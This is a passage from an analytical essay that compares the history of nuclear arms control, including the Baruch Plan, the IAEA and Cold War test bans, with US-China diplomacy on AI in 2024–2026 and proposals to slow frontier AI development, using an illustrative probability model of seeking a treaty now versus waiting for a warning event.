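They also separate two tasks that AI proposals often mix up. The IAEA checks that nobody diverts material from a country's civilian programme to weapons, while arms control verification lets governments check that they are keeping their promises to each other. The IAEA's checks might be a model for inspecting the customers of an American cloud company, but they would not satisfy a Chinese official who suspected the American government itself of hiding a training run.

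The debate over the hydrogen bomb supports their advice. If officials had spent a few months developing Fermi and Rabi's idea, Truman would have had a mutual ban to consider in 1950, even if Stalin had refused it. An open exchange among experts might also have exposed the Air Force's mistaken count of Soviet earthquakes sooner.

The superpowers eventually tried something close to what Panda and McKeon propose. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Two years later the two governments brought into force the 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests. The experiment helped settle a dispute about measurement, but it took place only after Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy on inspection. Technical preparation can shorten the delay once leaders want an agreement, but it does little to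 persuade them to seek one.

### What the United States and China have agreed

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) describes how the talks resumed under Donald Trump. In September 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents involving AI.

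Xi then made a state visit to Washington. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The White House calls the subject of the dialogue "Super Intelligence", while Chinese accounts call it AI, so the two sides may still have to agree on what the dialogue covers.

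Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi asked the two countries to work together on its security risks and keep it under human control. The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

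| Date | What the two countries agreed | Can each check the other? |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans will control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Probably not |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI | There is no limit to check |
| September 2026 | A channel for reporting AI incidents | Only if it learns of an incident some other way |
| November 2026, according to Bessent | Humans will always be involved in military decisions that use AI | Probably not |

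Lonergan classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and avoid escalating by accident. They are not arms control, because they restrain neither country's AI programme and have no means of verification or enforcement. The understanding Bessent described covers far more decisions than the nuclear statement of 2024, but "involved" could mean as little as an officer taking a few seconds to approve a list of targets that a computer has drawn up.

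The two governments took these steps without first having a scare like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which counts against the strong claim that rivals must be frightened before they will cooperate. But the steps required almost no sacrifice, because each government already had its own reasons to keep people in charge of its nuclear weapons. Similarly, neither superpower had any bases to give up in Antarctica in 1959.

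The incident channel could be the most useful of the four. It would let one government tell the other that a malfunctioning system, rather than an order, had caused an attack. Bessent said in his November speech that either side would be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

But a government may not want to send such a warning, because it would be admitting a failure and perhaps revealing what its systems can do. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, Soviet officials said nothing in public until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. Governments then drew up a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in only five months. Unlike Chernobyl, an AI accident might leave nothing that another country's instruments could detect.

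### When China might accept limits

China's government has favoured early talks. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, it warned of miscalculation, escalating conflicts and damage to the strategic balance. Stan (2026) reported in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* that Xi was again promoting cooperation on AI on the eve of the meeting. But in its latest five-year plan, the government also tells the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development."

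A government may want early talks without wanting early limits. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the American and Chinese governments were still divided over AI chips and export controls, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American restrictions on chips as a test of the improved relationship. China would find a cap on training compute hardest to accept while it was short of chips.

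China has long declined to limit its nuclear weapons until the United States and Russia make deep cuts in their much larger arsenals. If it treats AI the same way, it will accept talks and rules on military use now but put off caps until it has caught up. This is only an inference, and Chinese leaders may see AI differently. Lonergan notes that they also view AI as a possible threat to Communist Party rule, which would give them their own reason to want it controlled sooner.

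### Proposals from inside the AI companies

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The proposal is close to Panda and McKeon's advice because it would give governments the means to slow development before they had agreed to do so.

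Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a general pause but called for a slowdown in September. He proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). It would require the leading AI companies to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories, and it would let the government block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

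The waiting period would have more effect as AI research sped up. If a company takes a year to build each much stronger model, a 90-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a quarter. If AI cut that year to three months, the wait would double the cycle's length. This is a sensible way to write a rule for a technology whose speed nobody can predict, because legislators would not need to know when the dangerous period will start.

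The proposal's weakness is that an American law would not slow down Chinese companies. The law would also have to pass, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would write rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

There is still a case for passing national laws first. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. Daley's scheme would also depend on national laws, because the secretariat could compare records only if companies had to keep them. A government that already had evaluators in its laboratories could show that oversight to a rival.

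### The risk that small steps come too late

In the three years after Kissinger and Allison called for urgent talks, the United States and China produced two statements about human control, a dialogue and a channel for warnings. None of these limits what AI systems anyone may train. If MIRI is right about the danger, this pace could easily be too slow. Small steps might make matters worse if leaders point to them as proof that they are dealing with the problem.

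Supporters of small steps can reply that a comprehensive treaty would not be quick either. START took nine years, and Trump has just rejected global rules on AI. For now, governments can only take small steps, ask for a treaty that they may not get, or do both. Progress may also speed up suddenly, as it did after Chernobyl, though that depends on a warning that people survive and understand.

The reply works better for some steps than for others. Chip lists, declared training runs and tested inspection methods would bring a limit on AI training closer. Rules for robot ships could prevent a clash at sea, but they would hardly help to bring about such a limit. Suppose a treaty would take five years to put into effect, including three years of technical work, and that each year carries a 10 percent chance that somebody builds an uncontrollable superintelligence. If governments start the technical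 work only when they are ready to negotiate, the chance of getting through those five years safely is 59 percent. If they have already finished it by then, only two years remain, and the chance rises to 81 percent.

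## How the advice on AI depends on what might have happened

Writers who use the history of the atomic bomb to advise governments on AI usually rely on a claim about what would have happened if events had gone differently. Those who call 1946 a lost chance assume that different American terms would have produced a treaty, while those who recommend waiting for a warning event assume that the superpowers needed the Cuban Missile Crisis before they could limit their weapons. The table lists five such claims, how well the evidence supports each one, and which advice on AI would be weaker if it were false.

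| Counterfactual | How well supported | AI advice that weakens if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| An early approach to Stalin, in 1944 or 1945, would have led to a treaty that he kept | Weakly. It might have reduced distrust, but Stalin would probably still have wanted a bomb | Seek a treaty now, because the 1940s were a lost chance |
| Fairer terms in 1946 would have led to a treaty | Weakly. Another negotiator could have dropped the veto clause, but the disputes over inspection and stages would have remained | Expect a rival to sign once the terms are fair |
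| With no hydrogen bomb test in 1952, both sides would have gone without the weapon | Weakly. The United States could have offered a ban at little risk, but Stalin would probably have refused | Stop just short of a dangerous threshold and expect a rival to do the same |
| With no Cuban crisis, the superpowers would not have made the agreements of 1963 to 1972 | Well for the hotline, partly for the test ban, weakly for the rest | Wait for a warning event before seeking limits |
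| The Cuban crisis could easily have ended in war | Fairly well, though nobody knows the odds | Act early, because waiting for a crisis is too dangerous |

The claims about an early approach, fairer terms and the hydrogen bomb all depend on what Stalin would have accepted. All three would be more believable if there were good evidence that he would have given up a Soviet bomb in return for an American halt. David Fischer, in *History of the IAEA*, counts Bohr's appeal, the Franck Report and Stimson's memorandum as three possible opportunities to avoid the arms race, but he doubts that "the inveterately suspicious Stalin" would have responded to any of them.

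If one of these claims is false, there is one less reason to accept the advice, but the advice may still be right. MIRI's case for a ban, for example, does not depend on what Stalin would have signed.

The advice to wait depends on a crisis that frightens leaders enough to change their minds but is unlikely to end in war. The two claims about Cuba are hard to reconcile with this advice, because much of the evidence that Kennedy was frightened is also evidence that war was close. Milder warnings, such as the fallout from the Bravo test, avoid this problem, but nobody can choose which kind of warning AI will produce.

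### A simple model of trying now or waiting

Governments could try for an AI treaty now and, if they fail, try again after a warning event. Or they could wait for the warning and make their first attempt then. The following model is the author's own illustration, with invented numbers. It uses four probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that an attempt now produces a treaty.
- *s* is the chance that a warning event comes in time and that people survive it.
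- *d* is the chance of a deal after such an event if nobody has tried before.
- *e* is the chance of a deal after such an event if an earlier attempt has failed.

Governments that try now can succeed at once or, if that fails, after a warning, so their total chance of success is *a* + (1 − *a*)·*s*·*e*. Governments that wait have a chance of *s*·*d*.

Suppose *a* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.6. The table shows what happens as the chance of a useful warning falls.

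| Chance of a useful warning (*s*) | Waiting | Trying now, if *e* = 0.6 | Trying now, if *e* = 0.5 | Trying now wins if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.335 | 0.2875 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.221 | 0.1925 | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.107 | 0.0975 | 0.11 |

When a useful warning is as likely as not, the decision depends on how much damage a failed attempt does. If it does none, trying now is better, with a 33.5 percent overall chance of a deal compared with 30 percent for waiting. If failure cuts the later chance of a deal from 60 to 50 percent, waiting is slightly better, at 30 percent overall compared with 28.75. But when the chance of a useful warning is only 10 percent, trying now is better even if failure does a lot of damage, because governments that wait will probably never get the warning they are waiting for.

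The advantage of trying now can also be written as *a*(1 − *s*·*e*) − *s*(*d* − *e*). The first part is what governments gain from the extra attempt, and the second is what they lose if its failure spoils a later one. If failure does no harm, so that *e* equals *d*, even a tiny chance of success now makes the attempt worthwhile. The early-treaty reading can therefore still be right even if Stalin would probably have refused, as the evidence suggests. A small *a* can be enough, as long as either *s* is small or *e* is close to *d*.

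The danger of war enters the model through *s*. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a warning as dangerous as the Cuban crisis, and Kennedy's lower estimate is right, so one such crisis in three ends in war. The chance of a warning that people survive is then 33 percent. Waiting succeeds 20 percent of the time, and trying now succeeds about 21 percent of the time even if *e* is 0.5, so the risk of war narrowly reverses the earlier result.

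The model counts every treaty as a success, including one that a government breaks in secret, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention. A bad treaty could leave its honest members worse off than no treaty. The model also leaves out what happens while governments wait. A treaty is worth less if it comes after a country has built thousands of weapons or trained a dangerous AI model.

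An attempt can also do harm, and Zaidi and Dafoe describe several examples from the 1940s. When Byrnes bargained directly with Moscow in late 1945, he offended the British and especially the French. The historian John Lewis Gaddis thinks that Truman weakened his bargaining position by committing the United States to international control before the Soviet Union had offered anything. Negotiations also raised public hopes, which gave Baruch and other American officials a reason to make sure that Moscow would get the blame if the talks failed. This is one way a failed attempt could reduce *e*, since diplomats who are preparing to blame each other have less reason to look for a compromise.

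On the other hand, *e* could be higher than *d*, because an early attempt might leave behind draft rules, tested inspection methods and officials who know their counterparts. Whether it does more good than harm is partly a historical question, and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency offers some evidence.

### Did the failure of 1946 harm later talks?

Governments set up an international atomic agency only in 1957, more than ten years after the Baruch Plan. The reasons for the delay matter because UN Secretary-General António Guterres has suggested an equivalent agency for AI, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

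Some of the best evidence that the failure did harm comes from Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. His paper *A forerunner of the NPT?* describes a new plan that Gromyko presented on 11 June 1947. Countries would have kept their own atomic plants, and an international commission would have inspected them periodically. The inspectors could also have visited mines and carried out special investigations of suspected violations. The next day Goldschmidt wrote to colleagues in France that the odds of an agreement had improved from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty.

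The Western delegations spent only a few meetings on the offer. They were busy working out the details of the American plan, which the Soviet Union had made clear it would never accept. In April 1948 they rejected Gromyko's proposals by nine votes to two. Goldschmidt had helped to write the technical case against the proposals, which was that inspectors could not stop a country from diverting material or find its hidden plants. He later pointed out that the same arguments would have ruled out the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The scientists and diplomats had come to believe so firmly in international ownership that they could not see the merits of anything less.

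Goldschmidt thinks that serious talks might have led, before anyone had hydrogen bombs, to a treaty that left two countries with a small number of atomic bombs. He does not claim that the talks could have abolished the bomb. Even the limited treaty would have required a long chain of events, and the first steps were unpromising. Gromyko still insisted that a ban on atomic weapons take effect before countries agreed on inspection, and Goldschmidt concedes that Moscow may have made the offer because it was sure of a refusal. His account is better evidence that Western supporters of an ambitious plan, having invested so much in it, became poor judges of a modest one. The same thing happened in the debate over the hydrogen bomb.

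By December 1953 the failure was having a more useful effect. President Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that his new proposal could go ahead without the suspicions raised by any attempt at a complete system of inspection. He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other bomb material to an international agency, which would distribute it for peaceful uses. This was supposed to gradually shrink their military stocks until neither superpower could destroy the other in a surprise attack.

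Soviet officials were sceptical at first, according to David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2016). But they saw a chance to gain influence and work with foreign scientists, and did not want the United States to dominate civilian atomic energy. They joined the main negotiating group in November 1955. In October 1956 a conference of more than 80 countries unanimously adopted the agency's statute, according to *Atoms for Peace* (1957) by Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the negotiations.

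The founders avoided the disputes of 1946 largely by asking for much less. In May 1954 the United States assured Moscow that the agency "was not intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons". The stock of material meant to reduce the arsenals came to almost nothing. Fischer reports that the United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20. In *Looking back*, Fischer finds that when the agency opened in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it was likely to be achieved soon. The American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

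The agency became more useful later. In the early 1960s the two superpowers found a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and Fischer thinks this cooperation survived their other quarrels. When countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agency already had inspectors ready to check compliance. This supports the case for building institutions before governments agree on what those institutions will enforce.

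An encyclopaedia entry on the *Baruch Plan* goes further and gives the plan too much credit, saying it established the basic principles of the later system. That system relies on inspecting plants owned by individual countries, which the consultants of 1946 had concluded could not give enough protection. It looks much more like the Soviet proposal that the West rejected in 1948. Elisabeth Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, observes that governments adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

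The failure of 1946 therefore seems to have damaged the chances of an agreement for several years, mainly because officials clung to the failed plan. The damage was not permanent. Its extent is hard to judge more exactly because Stalin died nine months before Eisenhower spoke, and his death may have helped more than any lesson from 1946. The agency's success also does not mean that another ambitious treaty would have been as easy to negotiate as before.

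Delay also caused some of the harm, and it would have done so even if nobody had proposed a plan in 1946. By 1953 American officials thought it was too late to verify that neither side had hidden a stock of bombs or bomb material. In the model, such delay lowers both *d* and *e*, so it is not a reason to wait.

A few years of damage to the chances of a deal could matter more for AI than it did in the 1950s, since the next warning might come within those years. But if time is that short, a useful warning is also less likely to come before it is too late. Suppose *s*, the chance that a useful warning comes in time, is 0.1, and a failed attempt halves the later chance of a deal, from 0.6 to 0.3. Trying now still leads to a deal 7.9 percent of the time, against 6 percent for waiting. Governments could also limit the damage by preparing a smaller proposal in advance and switching to it if the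 larger one fails.

### What one episode can show

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the attempt to control the bomb is in some respects a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the result. They recommend learning more from how people formed beliefs and made decisions than from the outcome.

The outcome alone can establish little, as Laplace's rule of succession shows. Suppose someone starts out considering every probability that such attempts succeed, from zero to one, equally plausible. After *n* attempts and *k* successes, the rule puts the chance that the next attempt will succeed at (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 1/2 before any attempt and 1/3 after one failure. It would take 18 failures in a row to bring the estimate down to 1/20, the value of *a* in the model.

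Anyone who gives an AI treaty only a 5 percent chance must therefore have other reasons. Two good ones are that great powers have rarely, if ever, given up a valuable weapon that had no substitute, and that inspection that satisfies one country can endanger another. Counting Bohr's appeal, the Baruch Plan and the hydrogen bomb debate as three separate failures would lower Laplace's estimate to 1/5, but it would exaggerate the evidence, because Stalin ruled the Soviet Union throughout and nobody offered him a ban on hydrogen bombs.

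The surviving records are also uneven. Zaidi and Dafoe concentrate on the United States because historians have written much less about Soviet policy. Someone who reads mostly about American mistakes may conclude that better American decisions would have changed the outcome, when the main obstacle was in Moscow. The Soviet documents that historians have obtained since the Cold War ended have mostly made it look less likely that a chance was lost.

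Other technologies offer more cases, though they are less similar to the bomb. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares nuclear technology with the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. A system like the one for nuclear technology might suit AI that poses serious and widespread risks, takes large resources to build and use, and depends on physical equipment that governments can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain might need something closer to the rules for genetic engineering. The choice of analogy therefore depends partly on facts that can change. If developers find a way to train dangerous models on a few ordinary chips, the comparison with uranium will be much less useful.

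### How AI differs from the bomb

In the late 1940s, an agreement between two governments could have covered nearly everyone able to build an atomic bomb. But a government that signs an AI treaty must also make private companies obey it. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that AI experts tend to have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments. Those ties make it harder for officials to know whose advice to trust, both when a company warns of a danger and when it dismisses one.

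Companies can also release a model to the public, and anyone who downloads it can copy it with almost no resources, whereas each new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to such a release. After the Cuban crisis, the Soviet Union shipped its missiles home, but if the warning event for AI involves a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, governments may learn the lesson and still be unable to remove the danger.

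Verification is harder as well. Many AI proposals treat chips as the equivalent of uranium, but inspectors cannot detect chips by their radiation. AI Frontiers points to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expects the few firms that now dominate chipmaking to lose their advantage. These problems lower the chance of a treaty now, but they may lower the chance of one later even more. Under the model's assumptions, a scare raises the chance of agreement from 5 to 60 percent. But if chips spread widely in the meantime, frightened governments might want a treaty more and be less able to enforce it.

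AI's strategic value also has no obvious point where it levels off, so rivals might keep racing even after a bad scare. AI Frontiers grants that superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage. In that case the value would jump instead of levelling off, and the leader would have even less reason to stop.

Some differences between the 1940s and today make an agreement more likely. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that today's great powers knew more about each other than those of the 1940s had, and that their interests conflicted less directly. The United States and China trade with each other and can watch each other by satellite. This advantage remains, but the disputes over chips suggest that it is smaller than it looked in 2021.

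Critics of the comparison often add that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to convince leaders of the danger. Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that the shock of 1945 persuaded leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not prevent that spread, and the first agency took more than a decade to build. Hiroshima did not produce a treaty in the 1940s, so the lack of a similar event cannot be the only obstacle to an AI treaty.

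### Is the comparison still useful?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike. These works mainly use the comparison to describe rivalry over AI with concepts from nuclear strategy (such as deterrence and stability), to identify mistakes to avoid, and to show that serious people can discuss radical ideas. They cite the bold plans of the 1940s for this last purpose, which makes similar ideas for AI easier to raise.

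The comparison is a good way to widen the discussion, and using it this way doesn't depend on what might have happened. Acheson and Lilienthal did propose international ownership of uranium mines, and that is true however Stalin would have responded to a better version. But the record of 1946 is much better evidence that such an idea can be respectable than that it can be feasible.

Lessons drawn from past mistakes are less secure than Hatz implies. One such lesson, from the failure of the Baruch Plan, is that proposals should not lock in one country's lead. This lesson doesn't depend on AI resembling the bomb, but it does depend on American dominance having been an important cause of the failure. If Stalin would have refused a fair plan too, governments should still offer fair terms but expect them to achieve less.

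Some lessons rest only on what happened, not on a guess about how Stalin would have answered a letter. Hatz reports one from the philosopher Toby Ord, who looked at how Soviet spies got through the security around the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build a very powerful system, because even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, rivals would steal the main ideas and stay close behind, leaving little time for that research.

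Hatz's review is less useful for judging whether the comparison does more good than harm. It covers works that set out to learn from nuclear history, and it leaves out discussions of the analogy that don't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth or that make no recommendations. Works selected this way were unlikely to conclude that the comparison is useless. Hatz also notes that earlier studies tended to look at the 1940s, while more recent ones more often look at the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later arms control. Writers have partly moved from asking whether the bomb could have been controlled at the start to asking how governments managed it afterwards.

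Several critics object to comparing AI with the atomic bomb at all. AI Frontiers favours working through existing bodies and technical standards, such as those for aviation and medicine. This is sensible for most uses of AI, but it offers little protection if a company builds a system that nobody can control. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that comparing AI to a nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. The events of 1946 give this some support, since Western delegates dismissed a partial offer for falling short of their complete plan.

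Gibbons thinks the comparison can mislead but finds it helpful on the concentration of power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that other people might use to harm millions. Gibbons wants to give the American government more time to deal with the dangers. So someone who rejects much of the comparison can still reach a conclusion close to that of people who rely on it.

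Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to the goal of a treaty itself. They stress how much AI could add to a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. Anyone who thinks a treaty would do more harm than good has more reason to oppose the attempt if it is more likely to succeed. Their disagreement with supporters of a treaty depends on whether a country would be in more danger from a rival that cheated on a treaty or from an AI race with no treaty, so better evidence about Stalin would not settle it.
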